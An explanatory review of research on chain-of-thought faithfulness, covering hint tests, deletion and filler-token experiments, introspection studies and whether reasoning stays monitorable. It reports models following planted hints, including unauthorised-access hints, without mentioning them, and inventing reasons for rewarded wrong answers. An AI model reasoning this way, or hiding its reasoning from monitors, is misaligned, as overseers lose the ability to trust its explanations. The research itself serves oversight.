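In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Tracing a long chain of thought token by token still takes a lot of computation. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*). They chose tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.

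Their system turns the traced circuits into a network of linked sentences, builds a second network from the model's activations on the written sentences, and measures how much the two differ. It treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness. They report that it outperforms earlier detectors on four sets of questions. However, the second network also comes from inside the model, so the system does not directly compare a computation with what the sentences mean to a reader.

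Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translated a model's activations into the words those activations made it more likely to write. They tracked these words across layers and along each chain, and trained a simple classifier to separate faithful chains from unfaithful ones. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) was 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for a Llama 3.1 model, where chance is 0.5. For Qwen3, a language model that judged only the text averaged 0.575.

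These scores depend on how the chains were labelled. Wang and colleagues define a faithful chain as one that consistently reflects the internal computation behind the decision, but they took their labels from two existing benchmarks, FaithCoT-Bench and BonaFide, and did not establish that computation for each chain. Shen and colleagues also used FaithCoT-Bench, whose labels rest on observable signs of unfaithfulness. A detector can therefore score well by learning which kinds of chain receive each label. In Wang and colleagues' results, faithful chains were associated with words about the task and about checking, and unfaithful chains with words about explaining and reporting. That difference may reflect how the model reached its answer, or it may only be stylistic.

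A detector with a score of 0.75 would also produce many false alarms if unfaithful chains were rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chains are unfaithful and the detector correctly classifies 75% of each group. It would flag 75 unfaithful chains and 225 faithful ones, so three quarters of the chains it flagged would be faithful.

### Whether self-reports draw on internal access

A model can describe itself correctly just by repeating what is usually true, as Claude would have done if it had added by carrying the one. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore require an introspective report to be both accurate, meaning that it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded, meaning that the process it describes helped to cause the report. They use "faithful" to mean only "accurate".

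The researchers trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose between washing machines that differ in five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers gave each character random preferences, so a model could not guess them from common sense, and never stated them in the training data. They later asked the models in a separate conversation how much each attribute mattered.

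The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make the intended choices before it could accurately describe the preferences behind them. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but only 0.25 with those it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report preferences. The smaller models also learned to choose well but did not learn to report their preferences accurately.

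The change seems to depend on where a model stores the preferences. In the later version of the large model, the preferences were stored five or six layers closer to the input, perhaps early enough for the layers that produce descriptions to use them. A 14-billion-parameter model also gave much more accurate reports when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

To test grounding, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, starting from the early and late versions. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to the models' choices and to their reports, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. This suggests that accurate reports drew on some of the same components as the choices. But the models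 with accurate reports all came from the late version and the others all came from the early one, so other differences between the versions could have contributed to the gap.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to report something about itself that it could not have copied from its training text. But reporting five preferences is simpler than describing the steps of a calculation. To test whether Claude's explanation of how it adds reflects its computation, researchers could suppress the features for numbers ending in 6, so that Claude answers 98, and then ask how it got that answer. If it still described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the explanation would not depend on the computation that produced the answer.

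## Planted hints: what the written reasoning leaves out

Circuit tracing showed Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from an answer that a user had suggested. Tracing takes a lot of work for each example, so most researchers use an easier test. They plant a suggestion in the prompt and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it.

### How a hint test works

Suppose a researcher tests a model on a multiple-choice question about what increases the risk of cancer, with the options red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity.

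1. The researcher asks the question and records the answer, which is obesity.
2. The researcher asks it again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as a note that a professor favours fish.
3. If the model switches to fish, the researcher keeps the case. If not, the researcher discards it.
4. Among the cases kept, the researcher counts how many chains of thought mention the hint as a reason for the answer.

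The two prompts differ only in the hint, so a switch to the hinted option is evidence that the hint caused the answer. The researcher then knows one cause without looking inside the network, and a full account of the answer should name it. The test doesn't show how the hint worked. The model may have copied it, or the hint may have led the model to write arguments for the hinted option that then decided the answer.

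Some switches happen by chance, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the model switches to the hinted option on 200 and to one of the two other options on 40. That is 20 for each unhinted option, so about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option probably happened by chance too. If 90 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the rate is 45% of the switches to the hinted option, but 50% of the 180 that the hint probably caused.

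Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on the next question even when it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by up to 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

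### Anthropic's 2025 study

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It used six kinds of hint:

- a person, such as a Stanford professor, suggests an answer
- the conversation contains an earlier answer that the model supposedly gave
- a black square marks the correct option in a series of solved examples, then marks the hinted option in the real question
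- the question comes with metadata that includes an answer
- the prompt contains grading code that accepts only the hinted answer
- a message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the system, and gives the answer

When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. For the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

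Chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions. Harder questions probably need longer chains, which might account for some of the difference in length.

Anthropic then tested whether training a model to rely more on its written reasoning might also lead it to mention more of what influenced it. The researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct final answers. The share of chains that mentioned the hint rose at first, by 63% of its starting value on MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

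In another experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test scenarios it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. It often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

These results come from multiple-choice questions that the models could answer without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic noted that models might have to reveal their reasoning on harder tasks.

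### Contradictions without a hint

Real prompts rarely contain planted answers, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unmentioned influences in ordinary questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of these attempts, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart.

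The researchers asked each model 4,834 such pairs of questions, repeating each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on similar questions, and its wrong answers went in that direction.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
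| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These rates aren't comparable with those from hint tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% is a share of all pairs, while its 25% in Anthropic's study is a share of the cases in which a hint changed its answer. A model could be biased in very few cases and still never mention the bias in them.

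The cause is also less certain than in a hint test, because nobody planted it. The different wording may have led the model to recall different facts, and its written reasoning may accurately show how it used them. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, only the facts were inconsistent, such as two release dates for the same film. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. (Both figures are medians across eight models.) Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the model's activations partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began.

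Ambiguous questions can produce false positives. Better filtering lowered the rates from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the study to 0.04–13.5%. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, so ambiguity alone could account for the lowest rates in the table.

### Open-weight models and the choice of judge

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with and without hints, then analyzed the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. According to Claude Sonnet 4, which judged the chains of thought, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation.

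DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young worded the hints more explicitly, which may have made the model more likely to mention them, and the two studies may also have used different versions of R1.

The choice of judge also matters. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases. Searching the chains for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the chains that the search had missed raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every chain, gave 69.7%. The gap between the last two methods depended on the hint:

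| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading key | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods differ most on chains that mention a hint without clearly relying on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours B, works through the problem, and arrives at B. The phrase search counted such chains as faithful straight away, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint and could reject them. Among the 2,034 cases with a professor's opinion, the search and panel accepted 883 chains that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only two that the search and panel rejected.

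The choice of judge changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the search and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young doesn't treat any of the methods as correct. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same judge.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less about the hint than someone who also reads the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the answer shown to the user. When a model followed a hint, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. These shares are rough because the search terms included common words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear for other reasons.

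### Rates on newer models

Anthropic wrote in some of its reports on newer models that hint tests no longer worked because the models had largely stopped using the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* checked this on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both released in 2026, and found that all of them still followed some hints that pointed to wrong answers. A person designed the experiments, and an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them.

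GPT-5 fairly often mentioned the hints it followed, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, even though they were among the most likely to follow wrong hints. The findings for these models, Gemini and the newest Claude models come from summaries of the reasoning, so the original chains may have mentioned more of the hints.

All thirty models mentioned wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap came from the test's design. Researchers can use a correct hint only on a question that the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without any help. In those cases, a chain that omits the hint may accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Without the questions that a model sometimes solved by itself, the gap fell to 19 points.

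The project also failed to reproduce Anthropic's results for R1. R1 followed wrong hints much less often than Anthropic had reported, and the project could not explain why. The measured rate at which R1 mentioned hints depended heavily on which model judged the chains. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, gave a rate close to the original 39%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher rate for the same chains. Much of the difference between published rates for R1 may therefore come from the judges.

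### The argument against treating reasoning as explanation

Barez and colleagues use the evidence from hint tests in a broader argument that a chain of thought doesn't by itself explain a model's answer. The argument has four premises:

1. To explain an answer faithfully, a text must identify the important causes and correctly describe how they led to it. It doesn't have to describe every internal operation.
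2. Chains of thought often fail to do this. They leave out hints that changed the answer, correct earlier mistakes without saying so, or describe a textbook method when the model used a shortcut.
3. These failures are likely to persist because of how transformers work. A transformer computes many things in parallel and can often reach the same answer by several routes, but its text presents a single line of reasoning.
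4. People rely on chains of thought as explanations anyway. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 217 made claims that depended on the text reflecting the model's internal computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

They conclude that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks, but they recommend it for communication and monitoring.

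The third premise is the weakest. Parallel computation rules out a complete transcript, but a short text could still correctly name the main causes, which is all the first premise requires. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the evidence about internal computation comes from smaller models.

Part of the evidence for the second premise is Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, which it gave only after answering. Much of the rest comes from hint tests, and critics have mostly argued about what those tests show.

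### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out. If a hint about fish makes a model think of mercury, and that thought leads it to answer "fish", a chain that mentions only mercury is incomplete but not false. It would be false if the thought of mercury had played no part in the answer.

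They first reproduced the usual result on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains did not mention it. But two other tests classed many of these chains as faithful, more than half in some models. These tests check whether the answer depends on the written steps or on what the model has learned about them.

They then measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees the original question and the chain it wrote without the hint. Researchers can change one of these at a time:

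| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of hinted answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hint | Written without hint | 10% | (starting point) |
| With hint | Written without hint | 30% | Direct: 20 points |
| Without hint | Written with hint | 35% | Through the chain: 25 points |

The figures in the table are invented, but Zaman and Srivastava did find an effect through the chain when the hint came from a professor. They found it in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the chains mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata gave the answer, and the effect through the chain was generally larger when black squares marked the answer.

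This is good evidence that the written reasoning affected the answer, but weaker evidence that the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it gave the model's real reason for supporting "fish". A chain of thought that supports "fish" will make that answer more likely whatever led the model to write it, even if the model wrote it to justify the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 chains. They took the increase with more chains as a sign that single chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, this chance rises with the number of chains whenever a chain might mention the hint. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 chains would contain at least one mention 89% of the time, but a person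 reading a single chain would still see no mention 87% of the time.

Their own judge was unreliable too. Only 36% of the chains it flagged as mentioning the hint did, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned it. When they repeated the two other tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions did not change.

Both sides can accept most of this evidence. A hint that changes the answer is an important cause, so a chain that omits it fails Barez and colleagues' standard even if everything in it is true. But the omission alone doesn't show that the model's stated reasons were false.

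### Hints that take work to use

A model may leave a simple hint out of its chain of thought because it can use the hint without writing about it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why a chain would mention anything. One reason is to do work that doesn't fit into a single forward pass, but using a hint such as "the answer is C" doesn't require that.

METR tested this by making the hints harder to use. It wrote 131 clues, ranging from plain statements of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails. It then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B the clues along with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten earlier attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model that now got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

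For each hint, the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the correct reading without writing any reasoning. They classed a hint as trivial if this probability was at least 99%, and as requiring written reasoning if it was 1% or less. The three hints they took from Anthropic's work were trivial for every model.

They also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one required the chain to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted a chain that showed every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This fails the strict definition because it gives a false source for the calculation, but it meets the relaxed one because it shows the steps.

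Even with difficult clues, the models did not reliably admit where their answers came from, as the strict definition requires. But difficult clues did make them show their work. Under the relaxed definition, METR found only three possible failures in 21,272 attempts with clues that required written reasoning.

The setup may have made the models more open than usual about their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers used a special prompt to make the models use them. The results held up when the researchers made modest attempts to get the models to hide their reasoning.

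### A complete account or a monitorable one

METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could detect that a model had used a clue, even if the model didn't admit it. METR gave o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Even with trivial clues, which the models often failed to acknowledge, it detected about 99%.

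A chain can therefore be monitorable without being complete. For example, if a chain makes no progress on a hard problem and then produces the right number, it can reveal that the model used a clue, even if it never mentions one. In Anthropic's experiment with rewarded wrong answers, the model sometimes switched abruptly to the hinted answer without giving a reason. A careful reader might have noticed the switch, even though a hint test would count the chain as unfaithful.

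METR's detection rate may not carry over to easier questions. Its problems were too hard for the models to solve on their own, so using a clue probably left an obvious gap in the reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, a model can write a plausible argument for almost any option, so its reasoning may show no gap even when it used a clue.

Monitoring could also fail if models learned to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that current models have little control over the form of their reasoning, even when they are told it is being monitored. This makes deliberate disguise harder, but a model doesn't need that control to omit a hint it can use without writing anything down.

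## Deleting or blanking the written steps

Hint tests show that a chain of thought can leave out something that affected the answer. It can also contain steps that had no effect. To look for such steps, researchers delete or change part of a chain that a model has written and ask the model for its answer again. If the answer stays the same, they infer that the model did not use that part.

### Four changes to a chain of thought

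Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. It usually wrote three to six sentences before answering. The researchers changed its chains in four ways:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer based on what was left.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
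- They reworded the chain, in case its wording carried a hidden code.
- They replaced the chain with dots, in case the model only needed more forward passes before answering.

In one question, the model's answer clearly depended on its written reasoning. The model had to find 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

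Rewording hardly affected accuracy, and dots gave no improvement over answering immediately. Lanham and colleagues took this as evidence that neither a hidden code nor extra computation explained why written reasoning helped. The effect of cutting the chain varied widely:

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Answers changed by cutting, averaged over cuts | Most answers that deleting all steps could change |
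|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 100% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 100% |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 63% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 8% |

If cutting the chain did not change the answer, Lanham and colleagues regarded the reasoning as post hoc, meaning that the model would have reached the same conclusion anyway. They saw no strong reason to expect such reasoning to be faithful. They also measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without a chain. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that models seem to write faithful chains only if they are capable enough at a task, but not too capable. They acknowledged that they had no independent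 way of knowing how the models reasoned.

The last column of the table is calculated from the model's error rates with and without written steps. When two answers to a question differ, at least one is wrong. On ARC Easy, the model was wrong 4% of the time with steps and 4% without, so at most 8% of its answers could differ. Its chains would therefore look post hoc on these questions regardless of how the model used them.

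The table also shows why researchers should compare answers as well as accuracy. On LogiQA, the steps barely raised accuracy, but cutting them changed about a quarter of the answers, so they must have hurt about as often as they helped.

On many tasks, deleting the steps can't affect accuracy much. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a 2025 analysis of more than 100 papers, found that written steps help mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, models were almost as accurate without them unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

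### Using steps without needing them

Deleting a chain of thought tests whether the model needed the written steps, not whether it used them. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may still add up a bill on paper and read the total from the paper. Taking the paper away would not change the total, even though the person was using it.

Suppose two models always take their answers from their written steps, and both get 90% of four-option questions right this way. Without steps, model A gets 90% right and model B gets 30%. If each model's errors with and without steps are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, A gives the same answer both ways 81% of the time and B 29% of the time. The test would suggest that A mostly ignores its steps, although both models use them every time.

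Adding mistakes to the steps would show that both models use them, because both would follow the mistakes to a wrong answer. But a capable model might notice and correct a mistake, so even here an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the steps.

A changed answer is better evidence. In one of their tests on chains that omitted a hint, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted the original chain as faithful if the answer changed. But a chain can affect the answer without giving the model's real reasons.

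### Correcting for a favourite letter

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison of model sizes with three families of open models. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without steps on 99.6% of ARC Challenge questions. By Lanham and colleagues' measure, its answers hardly depended on the written steps. But its accuracy was 24%, about the same as guessing, and it tended to choose the same letter.

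To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each model to answer without steps, shuffled the options, and asked again. They then calculated:

corrected score = share of answers that match with and without steps ÷ share of letters that stay the same after shuffling

A model that always chooses the letter A scores 100% ÷ 100%, or 1. Models A and B in the example above choose by content, so after shuffling they pick the same letter only 25% of the time. Their corrected scores are 3.25 and 1.17. The correction rightly gives a low score to the model with a favourite letter, but it leaves the misleading gap between models A and B.

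Across models and tasks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original scores and 74% of the variation in the corrected ones. Bentham and colleagues doubted that a measure so strongly correlated with accuracy could measure faithfulness well, since it would imply that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful.

The division may account for some of this correlation, because an accurate model has to choose by content, which makes the divisor small. But it can't account for all of it, because accuracy explained 86% of the variation when the researchers instead shuffled the options between the runs with and without steps, which made division unnecessary.

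These correlations use accuracy with steps, which was often similar to accuracy without them. For example, Llama 2 70B scored 76.6% with steps and 76.7% without them on ARC Challenge. Bentham and colleagues suggested that capable models may already have stored the information the steps would contain, but they did not test this.

Accuracy also complicates tests that rely on human judgments of faithfulness. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that 69% of the chains that human annotators labelled unfaithful in FaithCoT-Bench led to wrong answers. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the labels at least as well as every metric designed to detect unfaithfulness, though a language model acting as a judge did better. The annotators mostly found unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers, whereas the deletion measure gives its worst scores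 to accurate models.

### Thinking of a letter without writing it

In the cipher study, Prabhakar and colleagues used two prompts to keep GPT-4 from writing out the letters it decoded. One told the model to decode a word letter by letter but write an asterisk in place of each letter. The other told it to think of the correct letter without writing it down, and showed the same example solved first with letters and then with asterisks. With both prompts, GPT-4 did about as well as when it answered without steps, and it failed on most shifts.

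Prabhakar and colleagues inferred that GPT-4 needs the written letters as input for its final answer, and that the reasoning does not happen internally. The test supports the first conclusion, but the second is too broad. Even when GPT-4 wrote the letters, it worked out each one internally. The asterisk test shows only that GPT-4 could not decode several letters and combine them without writing them down. It could have failed for several reasons:

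- It may not have decoded the letters at all, because it could predict the next asterisk without doing so.
- It may have decoded them too late. If a letter emerges in a late layer, later positions can use it only in the layers above, which may be too few to assemble a word. A written letter enters at the bottom layer.
- It may have been able to do the calculation but not to start it on request. Following an instruction to think silently requires some control over activations.
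- The unusual format may have confused it. Lanham and colleagues suspected this when rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks.

Probes could help separate the first two explanations in an open model by looking for the decoded letters at the positions of the asterisks.

### Training a network to use dots

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a network can learn to calculate while it processes filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens such as dots. The researchers trained a four-layer network to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three items add up to 10, as do their second digits, and ignoring the carry leaves 0 in both places. On lists of 12 three-digit items, the network was 100% accurate with dots and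 66% accurate without them, which was close to guessing.

Dots help here because the task splits into independent parts. The model can add a different pair of items at each dot, then check in the next layer whether a third item completes the sum.

Half of the network's training examples contained written sums of pairs, from which it learned how to divide the work. Networks that trained only on dots gained nothing from them. Almost none of the networks that learned from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results gained anything from the dots either. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler tokens, but that their design did not rule it out.

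### Newer models that gain from filler

In December 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reported that many newer models do benefit. Models had to answer mathematics problems immediately, but some prompts added a count from 1 to 100 after the problem, and others stated the problem ten times. These are the results for generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations:

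| Model | Nothing added | With counting | With the problem repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

On easy competition problems, both counting to 300 and repeating the problem five times raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Meaningless Latin text worked as well as numbers.

Another reason repeating a problem may help is that a transformer processes each token using only the text before it. It first processes the opening numbers without the rest of the problem, but when they appear again in the second copy, it can use the whole problem to process them.

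The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Prabhakar and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus elsewhere in the cipher study but reported the asterisk test for GPT-4, which also gained nothing in Greenblatt's tests. Their negative result may therefore not apply even to other models from the same period as GPT-4.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that the gains depended on the model, the task and the type of filler. Using counting as the filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 72% to 82%, but several other models gained nothing.

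GPT-5.5 solved 98.5% of the multiplications and 99.8% of the arithmetic problems without written steps or filler, which left little room to improve. The researchers could not write the start of this model's answers, as they did for most of the others, so selection effects may have affected these figures. But if they are right, deleting the model's steps on such problems could change very few answers.

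A gain in accuracy from filler doesn't prove that the model reasons silently. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler in Qwen3-235B from receiving any information from earlier text, and in one multiplication test the gain remained, so it can't have come from work on the question at the filler positions. A loss in accuracy doesn't prove that filler disrupts reasoning, either. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5's multiplication accuracy to almost zero, but in these cases the model had abandoned the short answer format and written long outputs.

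### What happens at the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internal activations of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. To test whether the dots mattered, the researchers paired questions that used the same arithmetic but had different intermediate values, then copied the stored activations at the dots from one question into the other.

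After the copy, the first question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second question. The activations at the dots therefore carried information that influenced the answer. The model gave the first question's answer in only 6% of cases, so this information usually did not determine the answer by itself.

Brauer and colleagues also translated the activations in each layer into the tokens they favoured. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots in place of the written reasoning, the values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over many positions. The computation looked more like a single forward pass spread over the dots than the written steps carried out without writing them down.

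A related reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, could produce useful filler itself. When the researchers told it not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations was 39% with 25 dots and 46% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 29% without filler. The asterisk test was similar but had the opposite result.

### How many steps fit in one pass

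Filler gives a network more positions at which to calculate but no more layers, so, unlike written results, it doesn't let the network perform a longer series of dependent operations.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) distinguishes the size of a calculation from its depth. Size is the total number of operations, and depth is the longest series in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, so its size is seven. But the additions can be done in three rounds, by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of the results, then the last two numbers, so its depth is only three. A model that writes one result at a time needs seven steps, while a single pass needs room for only three rounds of addition. The number of steps in a chain of thought therefore doesn't show how many the model had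 to do in sequence.

Some problems need more rounds of computation as they grow. Suppose someone repeatedly shuffles five cups and asks where each one ends up. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs halves the list each round, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds and about a million take 20. Theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, in which the number of rounds doesn't have to grow with the problem. They generally believe the cup problem lies outside this class. Pfau and colleagues explain that adding filler keeps a transformer within TC⁰ as long as the amount of filler grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Enough written steps can let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰.

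This theory concerns problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't give a fixed number of reasoning steps per pass. Combining 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes ten rounds, and a model with dozens of layers might have room for them. But training might not teach the model to do this. Pfau and colleagues' networks needed special examples to learn a parallel method.

### Recurrent depth

A looped, or recurrent-depth, model runs some of its layers several times per token. If a 60-layer model runs 20 of its layers four times, each token goes through the equivalent of 120 layers, and the model writes no text between the repeats.

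Xu and Sato analyse looped models in which each loop updates every position at once, whereas a written step adds only one token. They prove, under standard assumptions, that looped models can solve some problems that chains of thought can't solve in the same number of steps, when that number grows slowly with the size of the problem. But chains of thought can estimate some quantities that a looped model without randomness can't, because a model writing a chain can choose its tokens at random. The proofs let the network grow with the problem, and they show that suitable networks exist, not that training would find them.

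A TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra makes only limited use of looping. Much of the concern was about future models. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the looping. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, feared that later models might reason almost entirely without text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that preserving and using chain-of-thought monitoring was a core research goal.

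Pachocki said that OpenAI's current models have no more than twice GPT-4's depth, but the effect of doubling the depth depends on the problem. If each step needs the result of the previous one, twice the depth allows twice as many unwritten steps. If the model can combine steps in pairs, as with the cups, going from 10 rounds to 20 increases the number of shuffles it can handle from about a thousand to about a million.

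Looping could also distort deletion tests. A model that can do more computation before each token will more often reach the same answer without its written steps, so its chains will look less faithful even if it uses them as much as before. Researchers with access to the network could measure the effect of looping directly by keeping the written text fixed and changing the number of loops. Outsiders could compare Astra with earlier models on problems of increasing depth, without allowing written steps.

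## Reading the answer from activations before it is written

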